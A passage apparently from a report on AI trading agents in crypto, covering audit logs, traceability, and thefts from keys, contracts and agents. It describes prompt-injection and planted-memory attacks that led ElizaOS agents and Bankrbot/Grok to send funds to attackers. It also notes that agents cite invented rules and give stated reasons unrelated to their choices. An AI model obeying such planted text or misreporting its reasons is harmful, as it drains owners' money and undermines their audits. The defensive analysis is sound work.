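The ratings are even less reliable. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another address. Ratings also have no fixed scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut the average to zero. Submitting a rating on Ethereum typically cost 5.5 cents. Under the standard, users are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, but they first need a way to tell which are honest. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of the reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% of those on Base as probable fakes working together.

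### How much activity comes from agents

There appears to be no reliable estimate of the share of blockchain activity that comes from trading agents. Zheng and colleagues cite over $250 million a day in bot trading on Solana's decentralised exchanges in January 2026, but this figure doesn't separate agents from bots with fixed rules.

Registrations are a poor substitute. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains in August. Its counts for Ethereum and Base were lower than those of Xiong and colleagues in May, probably because the two studies counted differently. If so, comparing their totals would not reliably show growth.

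Jin and colleagues also followed 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offered tools to other software. Between January and the start of August, 445 of them sent 87,359 successful transactions. About 15% were trades on decentralised exchanges, and the researchers couldn't classify 52%. When an agent had no wallet of its own, they used its owner's address, so people may have made some of these transactions themselves.

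Labels can mislead too. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) uses an "AI agent" class of 10,007 Ethereum addresses. The largest contributors to this class were exchange routers, arbitrage bots, vault strategies and operators of network services. They fit the paper's definition, but few people would call an exchange router an AI agent.

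Even a good detector would raise many false alarms while agents are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 active addresses belong to agents, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other addresses. It would flag 18 agent addresses and 49 others, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

### Recording why the agent traded

An investigator who has found the agent and its owner still needs records kept outside the blockchain to learn why the agent traded. According to Alqithami, mature systems log the proposed trade, the simulation results, the policy decision and the details of the signing request, as well as the final transaction. An owner should also keep the original instruction and whatever the model read.

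| Record | Example for the 500-dollar swap | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Put 500 dollars into ether today" | Whether the owner asked for the trade |
| Input | Prices, web pages and token descriptions | Whether planted text misled the agent |
| Model output | The proposed swap, the stated reason and the model's version | Whether the agent misread the instruction |
| Policy decision | Approved under version 3 of the rules | Whether the checks worked |
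| Signing request | The transaction's data and identifier | Whether the signed trade was the approved one |

The stated reason is the weakest of these. *Anumati* (2026) proposes that an agent record in ordinary language why it judged that a policy allowed an action. This gives an auditor a clause to check, but a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. The agents in DX Terminal Pro, for instance, cited rules that nobody had written. Running the model again on the same input may not show whether the stated reason was the real one, because the model may choose differently the second time.

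One missing field can make a log useless for checking a rule. Suppose the owner requires approval for swaps above 400 dollars. If the log records such a swap but has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore allows three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or there is too little in the record to decide.

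Before deciding what to log, the owner should write down the claims that someone may later need to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires a claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, who supplies the records, and how to decide the result. "The agent traded safely in November" does not meet these requirements, but "The owner approved every swap above 400 dollars in November, as version 3 of the rules requires" could if the owner also says who supplies the approval records.

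### The Policy Decision Record

Alqithami proposes a standard format for the approval itself, called the Policy Decision Record. It works with a second format that describes what the agent wants to do. For the 500-dollar swap, the process would be as follows:

1. The agent writes an intent: swap exactly 500 USDC for at least 0.198 ether before a deadline.
2. The policy engine checks the intent against the owner's rules.
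3. If it approves, the engine signs a record that names itself, the owner's account and the signer meant to receive the record. The record also contains the decision, the time of issue, a short expiry time and a hash of the intent. The engine can add tighter limits, such as an earlier deadline.
4. The agent gives the intent and the record to the signer, the program that holds the key.
5. The signer checks the engine's signature, its own name and the expiry time. It then calculates the hash of the intent again and compares it with the one in the record. It signs the transaction only if everything matches, and it must enforce any tighter limits.

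A hash is a short string that a formula calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If a compromised agent gets approval for 500 USDC and then changes the amount in the intent to 5,000, the new hash won't match the approved one, and the signer will refuse to sign. All the programs must also format the intent identically, because an extra space would change the hash.

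The signed record would let an auditor confirm that the engine approved this intent. But Alqithami's list of fields does not include the version of the rules, which *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes in its minimum record. If the owner raised a limit from 400 to 1,000 dollars in November, the auditor would need another source to learn which limit applied. The record also covers the intent, not the finished transaction, so the auditor must still check that the signer carried out the intent correctly. It does not contain the owner's instruction or anything the model read.

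### What a hash on the blockchain proves

An owner who keeps the logs can also rewrite them. Signatures don't prevent this if everyone who signed agrees to the change. *Anumati* therefore suggests optionally putting a hash of each record on an outside ledger that nobody can edit.

An owner could publish a hash of the whole log on a blockchain once a day. On Ethereum, this would cost about 40 dollars a year at about 11 cents per transaction. If someone later changes an entry, the log no longer matches the hash. The log can stay private until an auditor needs it. It should include some random text, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short entry and confirm the guess by calculating its hash.

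The hash proves that the log existed in this form when the block was made, but not that the log was true. An owner who posts the hash at midnight could have invented entries at any time during the day. The owner could even prepare two logs, one showing the agent at fault and one showing the policy engine at fault, post the hashes of both, and later reveal the more convenient one.

Independent records make such lies harder. If the engine and the signer each keep a log under a different company's control, an owner who wants to lie must persuade both companies to join in. Comparing the owner's records with the ledger can also reveal gaps. If the ledger shows that an account made 40 swaps in November and the owner produces records for 38, two are missing. The comparison can't reveal missing records of trades that the agent considered but didn't make.

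### Where the trail breaks

Anyone can create a new address for free, but it has to be funded, and that payment may reveal its owner. A mixer hides this link. In a typical mixer, 100 people each deposit 1 ether, and each later withdraws 1 ether to a new address. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the person withdrawing made one of the deposits, but not which one. From the amounts alone, an observer has a 1% chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. The observer's odds improve if someone withdraws five minutes after depositing, when few other people have used the mixer.

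A bridge splits the record of a transfer between two blockchains. It usually locks tokens on one and releases tokens on the other, and if it doesn't publish the link, an investigator has to match the two transactions by amount and time. An unusual amount, such as 4,317.22 USDC, is easy to match, but a transfer of 1,000 USDC may look like dozens of others.

Trades inside an exchange company such as Coinbase don't appear on the public ledger. If an agent deposits 5,000 USDC, makes 50 trades and withdraws ether to a new address, outsiders see only one deposit and one withdrawal among thousands. The company sees every trade and knows the customer's name. An owner who trades through Coinbase is therefore harder for the public to trace than one who uses a smart account, but easier for a court to trace.

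These gaps support Marino and Juels's warning that investigators may be unable to connect a harmful contract to the agent that made it. They matter less to an owner investigating their own agent, because the owner already knows which addresses it used.

### Privacy and separate addresses

Honest owners also have reasons to avoid being traced. A rival who sees that an account buys ether after every 3% fall can copy the strategy or buy first. Anyone who connects the account to its owner's name can also see how much the owner holds in it and every trade it has made.

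Wang's AESP system offers three levels of privacy. The agent can use the main vault's address for everything, use one address for incoming and another for outgoing payments on each blockchain, or use a new address for every transaction. The software derives each new address from the owner's master secret and a label that includes the agent, the direction of the payment and the transaction. Outsiders can't tell from the addresses alone that they belong together, but the owner keeps an encrypted tag for each transaction that records which agent made it and which policy applied.

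The weakness of temporary addresses is that returning funds to the vault publicly links each address to it. If 20 temporary addresses each make one trade and then pay the same vault, an observer can link all 20 trades. Paying an address's fees from the vault creates the same link.

AESP collects the funds about every four hours, varying the interval by up to 30%. It shuffles the addresses and handles them in batches of five. Wang acknowledges that this obscures the timing and order but doesn't remove the links. Wang plans to test the design on 1,000 simulated transactions but has not yet published results.

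Separate addresses also make spending limits harder to enforce on the blockchain. A smart account can cap its own spending at 2,000 dollars a day, but it can't add up the spending of 20 addresses that seem unrelated. AESP's caps therefore depend on its signing program, which can identify all the addresses.

An owner can show an auditor the tags for selected trades without publishing the rest. Alqithami suggests also attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each Policy Decision Record, which would show that a trade followed an approved policy without revealing the policy. But neither method proves that the owner has disclosed every trade, because outsiders who can't link the agent's addresses can't tell whether the owner has left one out. An owner who needs to prove that an agent never broke its rules may have to make it trade from one known account and accept that rivals can watch.

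## Attacks on the agent, the keys and the contracts

Tracing a theft seldom gets the money back, so an owner needs to know how thieves can take it. They can mislead the agent, obtain the keys or signatures that control the money, or exploit a contract that holds it.

Thieves took $8.74 billion in cryptocurrency in the first ten months of 2026, according to *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026). A single theft from the exchange Binance accounted for $6.36 billion. Without it, losses were about 5% lower than in the same months of 2025, although the number of incidents rose from 120 to 325. These totals don't show how much trading agents lost.

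Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) traced 88.3% of the quarter's losses to compromised keys and signing systems. Flaws in smart contracts caused 44 of the 67 incidents but only about 11% of the losses, an average of roughly $2 million per incident, compared with $29 million for each of the other incidents.

Two attacks linked to North Korea made up three-quarters of the quarter's losses, and such attackers choose large targets, so the losses don't show that keys are eight times as dangerous as code for the owner of a $5,000 vault. CertiK (2026) put the average loss in the first half of the year at $3.8 million and the median at $138,703.

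### False memories in ElizaOS agents

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked agents built with ElizaOS, a framework whose bots managed over $25 million at the time. The software kept private keys away from the language model, but the model could still call the tool that sends money. In one test, an agent with a wallet read the replies to its posts on X and sent 0.001 real ether because a stranger's reply requested it. Telling the agent to treat such replies as untrusted data stopped this attack.

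The same instruction failed against a planted memory. ElizaOS kept conversations from all users and apps in one database and later showed them to the model. The researchers planted a false record through the chat service Discord. When someone on X asked the agent for a transfer, it sent the money, on a test network, to the researchers' address instead. The attack worked because the record looked like part of the model's own history.

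The researchers built a benchmark with more than 150 tasks and 500 attacks, and ran the multi-step tasks on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Planted memories still worked in 55.1% of cases on the most advanced model tested. The benchmark gave the false memory directly to the model, so this figure applies to an attacker who has already got the memory into storage.

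Training helped more than instructions did. Training a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of such attacks reduced the number that succeeded from 103 of 121 to 2. The tests covered only single-step tasks, and an attacker could look for false memories unlike those used in training.

These models are now several generations old. Stronger models in the study resisted both kinds of attack better, so current ones may well do better than those tested. But an owner can limit the loss without relying on a better model. If the session key permits only swaps that pay the vault, it blocks any transfer that a false memory redirects elsewhere. A false memory that makes the agent prefer a worthless token can still cost money if the allowlist includes that token.

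*SoK* recommends labelling each stored memory with its source, giving it an expiry date, and comparing it with the blockchain. The comparison would expose an invented record of a past transfer, because the blockchain would not contain that transfer, but it would not expose a false statement about what the owner wants.

*SoK* describes 12 routes by which an attack on one part of the system causes harm in another. It identifies four as the most immediate: text that triggers a payment, a tool that supplies false data, a tool that alters a transaction after the agent has chosen correctly, and a compromised plug-in. Comparing several price sources can reveal false data, but only a signer that compares the transaction with the agent's request can detect an alteration.

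Other routes cause harm gradually, such as a price feed that is always slightly wrong. *SoK* describes its evidence for two of the 12 routes as more speculative. It is also unreliable on some details of the payment standards. For example, it says that ERC-8004 includes spending limits, which it does not.

### Two thefts involving Bankr

Bankr is a service whose agent, Bankrbot, carries out trades that users request in ordinary language. On 4 May 2026 an attacker posted a Morse code message on X that made Bankrbot and xAI's Grok transfer 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) valued the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

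The exploit of Grok's wallet didn't require a stolen key. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that uses it, and that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. A membership token in Grok's wallet had also expanded the wallet's permission to make transfers. A transfer cap of $1,000 a day would have cut the loss by more than 99%. Holding a token also shouldn't be enough to give a wallet new powers, since strangers can send most tokens to any public address.

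On 19 May, Bankr halted all transactions after an attacker got into 14 of its wallets. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000, and some users reported losing up to $150,000 from a single wallet. Bankr promised to repay everyone.

Accounts of the cause differ. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed prompt injection through the connection between Grok and Bankrbot. But Austen Allred, a victim, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his account, which suggests that the attacker had the private keys. Bankr told victims to create wallets with new recovery phrases, which would be unnecessary if the attacker had only misled the agent.

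The right control depends on whether the attacker used prompt injection or stole the private key. A limit in Bankr's own software would cap losses from a prompt injection, but not from a thief who signs with the key. If each user had a smart account and Bankr held only a session key with a rolling cap of 1,000 dollars a day, the 14 wallets together could have lost at most 14,000 dollars a day in either case.

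### One signature for the whole account

The owner's key can change every limit, so thieves also target the owner. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a supposed trading agent that installs malware. The malware replaces the wallets in the victim's browser with copies that send the password to the attacker. Owners should try out new agents only on a computer that has never held their key.

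EIP-7702 lets an ordinary account adopt a contract's code, so a thief may need only one signature from the victim to empty it. In *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simulated network. After the victim signed an authorisation for malicious code, the victim's next transaction triggered the code, which took nearly all of the account's 10,000 test ether. The code also took 0.1 ether that another contract later sent to the account.

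The researchers also examined more than 150,000 real authorisations and related transactions, involving over 26,000 addresses. Contracts linked to crime received nearly half of the authorisations. Thieves who already had users' private keys may have signed some of these, so the figure is not the share of users who fell for phishing. The loss figures are hard to reconcile. The study lists a victim who lost over 3,300 ether, but the two most damaging contracts took a little over 400 ether each.

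Some authorisations are valid on any blockchain. In another test, the researchers used a single signature to empty the same address on three simulated networks. But the signature works only where it matches the account's transaction counter, and the counters matched on all three networks because the accounts were new. An account with a different transaction history on each network would be harder to empty this way.

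If EIP-7702 code enforces a spending cap, an authorisation for malicious code removes the cap by replacing that code. An agent with only a session key can't sign such an authorisation, but its owner can. If the owner's account also controls a vault, the malicious code may be able to withdraw from it. A waiting period would give the owner time to cancel the withdrawal, if the vault accepts cancellations from a second account. Qi and colleagues want every authorisation to carry an expiry date or other limits, and wallets to show clearly when an account uses another contract's code.

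### Bybit, Binance and signatures without stolen keys

Requiring several signers doesn't help if the attacker misleads them all. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor (IBTimes UK, *Who Is TraderTraitor?*, 2026). The exchange's wallet was offline and needed several signatures, but Check Point Research concluded that the attackers got past these protections by manipulating the interface. The signers saw a routine transfer, but the transaction they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet's code.

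The money left in transactions after the one that replaced the wallet's code, so a post-condition that checked only balances would not have blocked the replacement. A cap in the old code would have disappeared with it. A mandatory delay on code changes could have stopped the theft if someone had noticed the change in time. The signers could also have decoded the transaction on a separate device that didn't depend on the compromised interface.

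In the Binance theft of October 2026, the attackers may not have needed the keys either. Binance found no evidence that any had leaked, and its early findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop and the system that submits withdrawals. According to Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), TRM Labs analysts saw valid signatures on several blockchains within about half an hour, which suggested that the attackers had reached the signing system. The signer therefore needs its own withdrawal limit that a compromised server can't change.

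Issuers and other firms froze $2.7 billion to $3 billion of the stolen money. Radcliffe (2026) reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the thieves converted stolen assets mainly into ether, which can't be frozen this way. Binance said it would cover the losses but temporarily suspended withdrawals. An owner whose agent traded there couldn't have moved their money elsewhere during the suspension.

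The tools that protect keys can also have flaws. Coldcard devices, which are meant to keep bitcoin keys offline, generated some predictable recovery phrases. Attackers guessed the phrases and took about $116 million without touching the devices, Fortune (2026) reported in August. In May, an attacker exploited a flaw in how THORChain's validators jointly sign with shares of a key, according to Nominis' *Monthly Report* (2026). An owner can limit the damage from such flaws by using a smart account that requires signatures from two devices from different manufacturers.

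None of these thefts involved breaking the signature method. Ethereum's ordinary accounts use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Lattice cryptography, a leading candidate to replace ECDSA, uses different mathematics, so attacks on lattice schemes don't by themselves weaken today's wallet signatures.

If someone broke ECDSA, limits on the session key would be useless because the attacker could sign as the owner. A smart account has an advantage because its code can require a different signature method while the address stays the same, but the owner must make the change before an attack.

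### Bugs, upgrades and false prices

A contract runs its code even when the code does something its developers didn't intend. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error to steal $128 million from the exchange Balancer (OpenZeppelin, 2026). Contracts calculate in whole units, so rounding the result of a division can add or remove a fraction of a unit. Each error is worth almost nothing, but the attacker found a way to make many of them add up.

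Other bugs undermine the controls that owners rely on. In May 2026 an attacker took $6.7 million from TrustedVolumes by joining its list of approved signers, which the contract let anyone edit. The same month, a faulty check in an add-on to the exchange Ekubo let a thief take $1.4 million through token allowances that users had already granted. Halborn (2026) describes both cases. The exact allowances recommended earlier would prevent this second kind of theft.

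A contract can also become unsafe when the network changes. Some older contracts relied on ordinary accounts being unable to run code. After EIP-7702 allowed them to, an attacker used this to get past a protection in the POT token, as OpenZeppelin explains.

Even if a contract's code is correct, an attacker who gains the power to upgrade it can replace that code. In June 2026 an attacker used keys stolen from a developer's computer to take over a Humanity Protocol bridge. The bridge's administrator account required three of six keys, and the attacker had three. According to The Defiant, the attacker installed a malicious version of the bridge contract and took 141 million of the project's H tokens in one transaction.

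On another blockchain, the attacker used the same kind of power to create 300 million new tokens, which raised the supply there from about 141 million to 441 million. Someone who had held 1% of the tokens now held 0.32%, even though no tokens had left their wallet. A spending cap can't prevent this kind of loss, but an owner can limit it by capping how much of the vault the agent may put into any one token.

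A contract with no bugs can still act on a manipulated price. In October 2022 a single rich trader drove up the price of MNGO, the token of the lending platform Mango Markets, more than tenfold. The platform's oracle correctly reported the inflated market price, which let the trader borrow about $110 million of other customers' deposits. A lower limit on borrowing against MNGO would have reduced the loss.

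The same weakness can defeat the price check on an agent's trades. In the earlier pool of 1,000,000 USDC and 400 ether, a purchase of about 414,000 dollars doubles the price of ether. An oracle that reads only this pool could then report ether at 5,000 dollars when it is worth 2,500. If nobody else trades before the buyer sells the ether back, the buyer loses only about 2,500 dollars to the 0.3% commission on the two trades.

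A vault that accepts prices up to 3% worse than the oracle's would then accept 0.097 ether, worth only 242.50 dollars, for 500 dollars. With a rolling cap of 2,000 USDC a day, bad prices could cost the owner 1,030 dollars in a day instead of 60. Averaging the price over half an hour makes this attack much more expensive, because the attacker has to hold the price up while other people sell into it. The average also lags behind real price changes, so the vault may reject honest trades in a fast market.

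### Audits, proofs and delays

Before deploying a contract, developers often pay specialists to audit it by reading and testing the code for flaws. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 23,818 public audit findings from 22 firms and 218 thefts that cost about $7.76 billion. These counts can't be used to calculate a success rate for audits, because nobody knows how many of the findings would have led to a theft if the auditors had missed them.

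Audits also cover only part of the risk. The two largest thefts of the second quarter of 2026 involved compromised signers at the exchange Drift and a KelpDAO bridge that relied on a single validator. Hacken (2026) judged that a conventional code audit would have caught neither weakness. It also found that losses from contract flaws had fallen from $263 million to $88 million in a year. This is weak evidence that code is getting safer, because the $223 million theft from the exchange Cetus made up most of the earlier figure.

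AI models can also look for flaws in contracts. In late 2025 Anthropic tested ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had exploited, and together the models produced working attacks on 207. Models have improved since then. Developers can use them to check a new vault before anyone deposits money, but attackers can use them to search old contracts that nobody can change. This might help explain why thefts have become more frequent, though the theft counts alone can't show it.

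A formal proof goes further than an audit. The developer writes down a property, such as "the agent's key can never spend more than 2,000 USDC in 24 hours", and software checks a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it for every possible input. The proof covers only that property. For example, a proof that the contract compares each trade with the oracle's price doesn't show that the price is right. A valid proof may also be about the wrong quantity, as Ghosh's first draft showed.

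The delay on upgrades described earlier helps only if someone is watching for new code and depositors can leave before it takes effect. The delay also slows bug fixes, so the administrator still needs the power to pause trading immediately.

| Loss | Audit or proof beforehand | Delay on code changes | Limit on amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer, $128 million | Could have found the error | No help | A withdrawal limit would have bounded the loss |
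| Humanity Protocol's bridge, 141 million H | No help, because the malicious code came later | Time to react | No help if the limit was in the old code |
| Bybit, $1.5 billion | No help, because the attackers misled the signers | Time to react | No help if the limit was in the old code |
| Mango Markets, $110 million | Only if it had considered price manipulation | No help | A borrowing limit would have bounded the loss |

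### More modules, more code

Each module (a small contract that enforces a rule in a smart account) gives the owner finer control but also adds code that can fail. If each module has an independent 1% chance a year of a serious flaw, an account with ten modules has nearly a 10% chance a year of a serious flaw in at least one of them.

A module is worth this risk if it prevents more loss than it causes on average. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance a year of stealing the session key to the 5,000-dollar vault and using it for 36 hours. With a rolling daily cap, a module that forbids transfers and rejects bad prices cuts the loss from 4,000 to 120 dollars, as calculated earlier, which saves an average of 194 dollars a year. If there is a 1% chance a year that someone empties the vault through a flaw in the module, the flaw costs an average of 50 dollars a year, so the module is worth adding.

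Suppose instead that the vault already allows only swaps at fair prices, but its cap resets at midnight. A module that replaces this cap with a rolling one cuts the possible loss from 180 to 120 dollars, which saves an average of 3 dollars a year. If the module carries the same 1% risk, it does more harm than good.

A module is less risky if it can refuse trades but can't move money. A flaw in it can't empty the vault. The flaw can block a legitimate trade or let through one the module should have refused, but the other modules still have to approve any trade it lets through. An owner can add such modules more freely, as long as the owner's own withdrawals don't have to pass through them.
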